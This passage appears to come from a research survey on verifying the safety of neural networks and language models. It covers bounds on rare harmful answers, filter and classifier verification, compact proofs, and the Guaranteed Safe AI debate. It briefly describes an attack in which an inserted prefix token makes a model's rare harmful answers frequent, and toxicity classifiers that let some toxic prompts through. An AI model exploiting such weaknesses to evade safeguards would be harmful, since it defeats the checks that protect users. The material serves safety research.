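Nazeri and colleagues search directly for unlikely harmful answers. They compare a model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then use the difference to decide which branches of the search to explore. They add the exact probability of each harmful answer they find to a lower bound on the model's total probability of giving one. The method can therefore prove that a model sometimes fails, but it can't prove that the model is safe.

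Researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, for the ingredients of an explosive. They counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of about 26% on the failure probability, which corresponds to only about 12 complete answers. With the same budget, the guided search found harmful answers with a total probability of at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a temperature of 1.0. The gap between these two limits is 13 orders of magnitude.

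For a similar prompt on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the guided search gave a lower limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of failure. If that were the true probability, a tester would need about seven million answers for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. In one test, the search found an unlikely token after which the model consistently gave harmful answers. An attacker who can insert that token at the start of the answer can make this rare failure happen often.

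Importance sampling estimates such small probabilities with far fewer runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version that alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and corrects for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten in the altered one. Among 1,000 samples from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimate is about one in a million. But if the altered model almost never produces some kind of failure that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low. Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates of this kind come with no guarantee of accuracy.

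Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate how often more common failures occur. They tested two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. For each of 1,821 sentences, they replaced words with similar ones to create up to 1,000 variants. They then fitted a normal distribution to the model's confidence in the wrong answer, and estimated that 97.18% of variants kept the right label with the first version and 96.60% with the second. The method assumes that the confidence scores follow a normal distribution, but they didn't fit one for 18% of sentences with the first version and 25% with the second.

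### Agreement with deterministic verifiers

Levy and colleagues compared their statistical estimates with a deterministic algorithm that computes the exact share of inputs that satisfy a property. On the six small networks where the exact algorithm finished within 24 hours, the two differed by at most one percentage point. A difference of one point is small enough for comparing two models, but too large for showing that failures are rare.

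The exact algorithm didn't finish on five ACAS Xu aircraft controllers. Estimating the share of inputs that satisfy the property took under 16 minutes per network and gave values from 97% to 99%. If these estimates are right, a deterministic verifier should refute the property on all five networks, because a single failing input is enough to refute it.

Marzari and colleagues add sampling to α,β-CROWN, a deterministic verifier. They run 350,000 random inputs through the network to estimate each neuron's range, then add a safety margin based on the statistics of extreme values. The verifier uses these ranges in place of its own, looser ones. The table compares the verdicts.

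| Competition benchmark | α,β-CROWN alone: proved / refuted / undecided | With sampled ranges, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 42 / 3 / 0 | 42 / 3 / 0 |
| Lattice networks | 15 / 17 / 0 | 15 / 17 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness distortions | 69 / 1 / 2 | 71 / 1 / 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 21 / 3 / 0 |

The sampled version took less than a third of the deterministic verifier's time on the two image benchmarks. It also passed all eight cases that the deterministic verifier left undecided, but without a deterministic verdict, this comparison can't show whether those cases are robust.

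Network size matters again with this method because the chance of error adds up over all the neurons. For 99% confidence on a network with 45,000 neurons, each limit can have at most about a one-in-nine-million chance of being wrong. For the five million feed-forward neurons that Kimi K3 uses for one token, the allowed chance would fall to one in a billion.

The safety margin can also be too small. On Marzari and colleagues' toy network with two inputs, their formula used 10,000 samples and gave an upper limit of 18.83, including the margin, which is below the true maximum output of 18.89. For the final output, they instead run CROWN on the sampled ranges, which gave a valid limit of 24.3 here. The set-based certificates on GPT-2 had a similar weakness.

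## Properties provable without verifying the whole network

Nobody can yet prove much about a frontier-scale model's weights, but some useful properties depend on only a small part of the system or on the model's answer alone. The table sorts the main candidates by what must be analysed to prove them.

| Property | What the proof has to analyse | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A filter catches every input in a given region | The filter's few thousand weights | Whether real sentences land in that region |
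| One block of a network keeps its outputs within limits | That block | Whether the block's inputs stay within the assumed limits |
| A small circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the full model | The circuit and the full model together | Inputs outside the chosen region |
| An answer has the right format | The answer | Whether its content is correct |
| A program meets its specification | The program | Whether the specification is right |
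| A small transformer reaches a certain accuracy over all inputs | All its weights, with help from an explanation of how they work | Anything about larger models |

### Filters in front of a language model

A developer can place a small classifier in front of a chatbot. If a user asks "Are you a robot?", the classifier recognises the question and sends it to a program with a fixed, honest reply rather than to the language model. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, propose such filters because they doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the growth of language models.

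Two filters of this kind make up the competition's safeNLP benchmark. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a human, and the other recognises medical questions. Each has 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. A separate embedding model first turns the sentence into numbers.

To write a specification, the researchers take a known question and generate up to 16 variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They embed the variants and draw the smallest box that contains them. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly.

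Such a proof covers the filter but not the embedding model, which has 22 million parameters in the smallest version tested. A new wording can land outside every proved box, and an unrelated sentence can land inside one. Casadio and colleagues measured both problems. With their best training method, the verifier Marabou proved 22% of the boxes for identity questions and 73% of those for medical questions. The proved boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the test variants, respectively. For medical questions, the test had as many variants as were generated from the 989 sentences that defined the boxes, so coverage of entirely new wordings may be lower.

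Unrelated sentences were much rarer. Only 3 of the 3,400 boxes for identity questions contained a sentence from the wrong class, such as "You a chump". That mistake is harmless in a filter that catches risky questions, because the user gets an unnecessary disclosure, but it would be dangerous in a filter that certifies questions as safe.

The size of the language model also matters indirectly. When Casadio and colleagues used embedding models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou proved at most 12% of the identity boxes and 25% of the medical ones, even though the filters were still small. The larger models spread the variants over much larger boxes, which are harder to prove.

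### Verifying only the last layer

Companies also use language models as filters. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three language-model classifiers to detect toxic text, the largest based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They verified only the final step, which multiplies the model's last internal numbers by weights, adds a constant and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.

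This step is so simple that the verifier can find the exact lowest score in a box. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is zero, the first number lies between 1 and 3, and the second lies between 0 and 1. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. If the classifier flags everything above 0.5, it flags every point in the box.

The researchers drew boxes around the internal numbers for 10,000 toxic prompts. Every configuration they tried contained points that the classifier would let through. Running the prompts would have shown the same thing without verification, because some of them scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, and a box that contains a misclassified prompt has to fail.

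Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the prompts and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 other toxic prompts, the classifiers caught 85%, 100% and 86% respectively, so the fitted distributions don't predict detection rates well. They acknowledge that neither method guarantees anything about the transformer beneath the last layer.

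### Splitting a network into parts

Assume-guarantee verification checks a whole network one part at a time. The verifier proves that the outputs of the first part always lie in some set A, and then that the second part behaves correctly for every input in A, so it never has to hold both parts in memory at once. Ladner and Althoff have proposed this approach for language models but have not yet achieved it.

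In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues say the main reason for verifying a network in parts is that networks are growing faster than GPU memory. Their framework, CoVeNN, can use any existing verifier for the parts and repeatedly refines its assumptions.

Choosing A is the hard part, as *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) noted. For example, in the two-input network from the first section, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and their sum z never exceeds 2. If A states only that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, the second proof can show no more than z ≤ 4. Adding the condition |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, which is true for every input, lets the second proof reach the exact limit of 2.

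A verifier that cuts the network after every layer and describes each A as a box is therefore doing IBP, and the slack multiplies in the same way. Recording how neurons are related would prevent this, but a layer of 7,168 numbers, the width of Kimi K3, has about 26 million pairs. Cutting the network in fewer places loses less precision but needs more memory.

Researchers can also try to prove that a small part of a network, which interpretability researchers call a circuit, approximates the whole network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit's outputs stay within a distance δ of the full network's for every input in a region. A verifier could then check other properties for that region on the circuit alone, if they hold with a margin larger than δ.

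The first proof is no easier than ordinary verification, though. It requires running α,β-CROWN on the full network joined to a copy of the circuit, which is larger than the network alone. Finding a small circuit also takes many proofs. For a network with 1,000 components, removing components one at a time takes about 1,000 verifier runs, and ensuring that no single remaining component can be removed can take up to a million. Hadad and colleagues tested the method on standard image networks, where circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input.

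The same reasoning works for a machine that contains a network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to derive a specification for the network from the safety requirement for the whole system. A neural network verifier proves that the network meets the specification, and a theorem prover, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, handles the rest of the proof. This approach suits small controllers. Nobody can prove in advance that a frontier-scale model meets its specification, but a program can often check each answer before anyone uses it.

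### Checking the answer instead of the weights

Constrained decoding guarantees that an answer has a specified format. Before each token, a program works out which tokens a grammar allows next, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest.

Suppose a model has to give a drug dose as a whole number. It assigns a probability of 40% to "about", 30% to "5", 10% to "50" and 20% to other words. A program then removes everything except the numbers and rescales their probabilities to 75% for "5" and 25% for "50". The answer will be a number whatever the model's weights are, and the extra work of filtering depends on the grammar and the vocabulary, not on the number of parameters.

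An answer in the correct format can still give a dose of 50 when the right dose is 5. A stricter grammar that allowed only the numbers from 1 to 10 would rule out this tenfold overdose, but it would also force the model to name a dose when the best answer was "ask a doctor". Even with a grammar, an answer cut off by its length limit may be incomplete and break the format.

Many technical answers allow a more thorough check. The competition includes networks that predict how to run an electricity grid for a given demand. According to Ladner and colleagues, the specifications cover power balance, transmission line capacity, generator limits and voltage. Proving that the predictions meet these constraints for every demand in a range requires a verifier, but an operator can check a single prediction by putting its numbers into the grid's equations. This takes the same time whether the prediction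 came from a small network or a frontier-scale model. If the check fails, the operator can fall back on a conventional solver.

Programs are a harder case, because a program has to work for inputs nobody has tried. A language model can write a proof along with the program, and a small, trusted checker can confirm that the proof is valid. The quality of the guarantee then depends on the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

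Output checks can't replace verification for every property. Local robustness, for example, depends on the answers a model would give to other inputs, so no check of a single answer can establish it. A check also doesn't make the model useful, since a model whose answers always fail the check would be safe but never give a usable answer.

### AI-written proofs and branch and bound

Proofs of this kind used to take too much labour for most purposes. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, after six years of work. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole classification in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff produced the computer-checked version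 in 24 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic's agents, with one researcher in charge, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Verifying software is a somewhat different task, because someone also has to decide what each part of a program should guarantee to the others. *Local Success Does Not Compose* tested language models on programs with two to five functions and found that the models struggled to write specifications that fit together. The tests predate the strongest current models, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

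Agents capable of this may still not be able to prove that a large network is robust, because a branch-and-bound proof can have 10³⁰ cases even when the network has only a hundred unstable neurons. An agent could translate the proof into a proof checker's language, but the checker would still have to go through every case.

Fermat's Last Theorem covers infinitely many numbers, yet its proof has a manageable length because one argument deals with all of them at once. There may be no such argument for a trained network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. If every true property of such networks had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the network, NP would equal the related class coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. So some networks probably have true properties with no short proof. It is unknown whether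 this applies to the networks that training produces.

AI-written proofs could make verifiers more trustworthy, even if not faster. In the 2026 regular track, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Agents could prove that a verifier's code is sound, and would need to do this only once per version. Ladner and colleagues also name a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to supply a checkable proof with each "proved" verdict.

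### Short proofs from an explanation of the network

A shorter proof has to come from some regularity in the network that lets one argument replace many cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such regularities by first working out how a network does its task. (Jason Gross, who led this work, is not the Gross who calculated the token probabilities for Mistral-7B.)

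151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, were trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time. Before rescaling, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to. In a sequence whose two largest numbers are 10 and 5, the 10 gets nearly 500 times as much weight as the 5, so the model answers "10".

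The researchers then proved lower limits on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation to treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

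The second strategy is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five points. To cover the sequence 10, 3, 7, 5, the proof checks sequences that keep the largest number, 10, and the last number, 5, and fill the other places with only 3s or only 7s. Because of a property of these one-layer models, a model that gets all of those right must also get the original right.

The last two rows differ because only one of the proofs combines terms that depend on the same token before taking the worst case. Suppose one part of the model contributes 10 if a certain token is present and 0 otherwise, and another part contributes 0 if the token is present and 10 otherwise. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0, because it assumes that the token is both present and absent. Moving the part of the second contribution that depends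 on the token into the first removes the contradiction.

The second strategy's running time grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the sequence length. For a one-layer model with GPT-2's vocabulary and 1,000-token sequences, the proof would need about 10²¹ operations, or a month on one leading 2024 graphics processor. It would cover about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ sequences, but the strategy only works for models this simple on exactly defined tasks.

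Gross and colleagues also ran into a problem that would get worse with size. One pattern in the matrix that controls attention is about 620 times stronger than the next, so they could replace the matrix with that pattern and make only a small error. To save more computation, they tried simplifying each of the smaller matrices whose product is the attention matrix. They then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.

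Later work has used the method mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a test where a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound, and cites follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The original study left feed-forward layers, layer normalisation and realistic tasks to future research.

Agarwal and colleagues translate a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Existing algorithms can verify such automata. The translation needs a table of the model's outputs for every combination of an input's beginning and ending, each up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum of two tokens for each, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. A proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only as far as their outputs agree.

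### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that machine-checked proofs are the only reliable way to control very capable AI. A short program can check a proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. Both also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a design with three components. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can concern a plan or a program that the AI has written, so it need not involve the AI's weights.

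Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof holds only for the world model it assumes, and that nobody has a detailed and accurate enough model for the most serious dangers. For instance, no set of equations predicts what a new virus will do in a human population.

Small control systems already show some of this difficulty. In the 2026 competition's cersyve benchmark, the verifier must prove that a controller stays safe from every state in a bounded region. This is close to what Guaranteed Safe AI proposes, since each network combines the controller with a model of the system it controls. But the nine tasks have only two to six state variables. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone, and its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof then holds for the approximation,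 and the real drone may behave differently. The variations in demand in the electricity benchmark likewise don't exactly match physical laws, according to its proposers.

Writing the specification can be just as difficult. For the safeNLP filters, two people judged whether each of 290 altered sentences still belonged to its original class, and their agreement score was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. People who disagree about whether a sentence asks a chatbot if it is human will find it much harder to agree on a definition of harm.

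Supporters can reply that an inexact world model can be enough. If the model allows for a range of behaviours wide enough to include the real system's, a proof that covers the whole range also holds for the real system. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they diverge. Many valuable specifications, such as a requirement that a program never leak a password through its outputs, involve little or no physics. People can also read and criticise a specification, which they can't do with a trillion weights.

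These replies are convincing for software and well-understood machines. They are weaker when the range of possible behaviours is so wide that almost no action would pass, or when harm appears too late for a fallback to help. AI-written proofs that take little effort to produce strengthen the supporters' case on labour, but they don't answer Dickson's main objection, because a proof checker can't establish whether a world model is true.

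The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the idea in practice with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI's proposed actions against a world model and gives a quantitative safety guarantee, starting with particular applications such as managing an electricity grid. A grid is a favourable case because engineers already have trusted equations for it and agree on its limits. A working gatekeeper there would be strong evidence for the approach in engineering, but little evidence that anyone can write a comparable model of a disease outbreak or of how people respond to a chatbot's advice.
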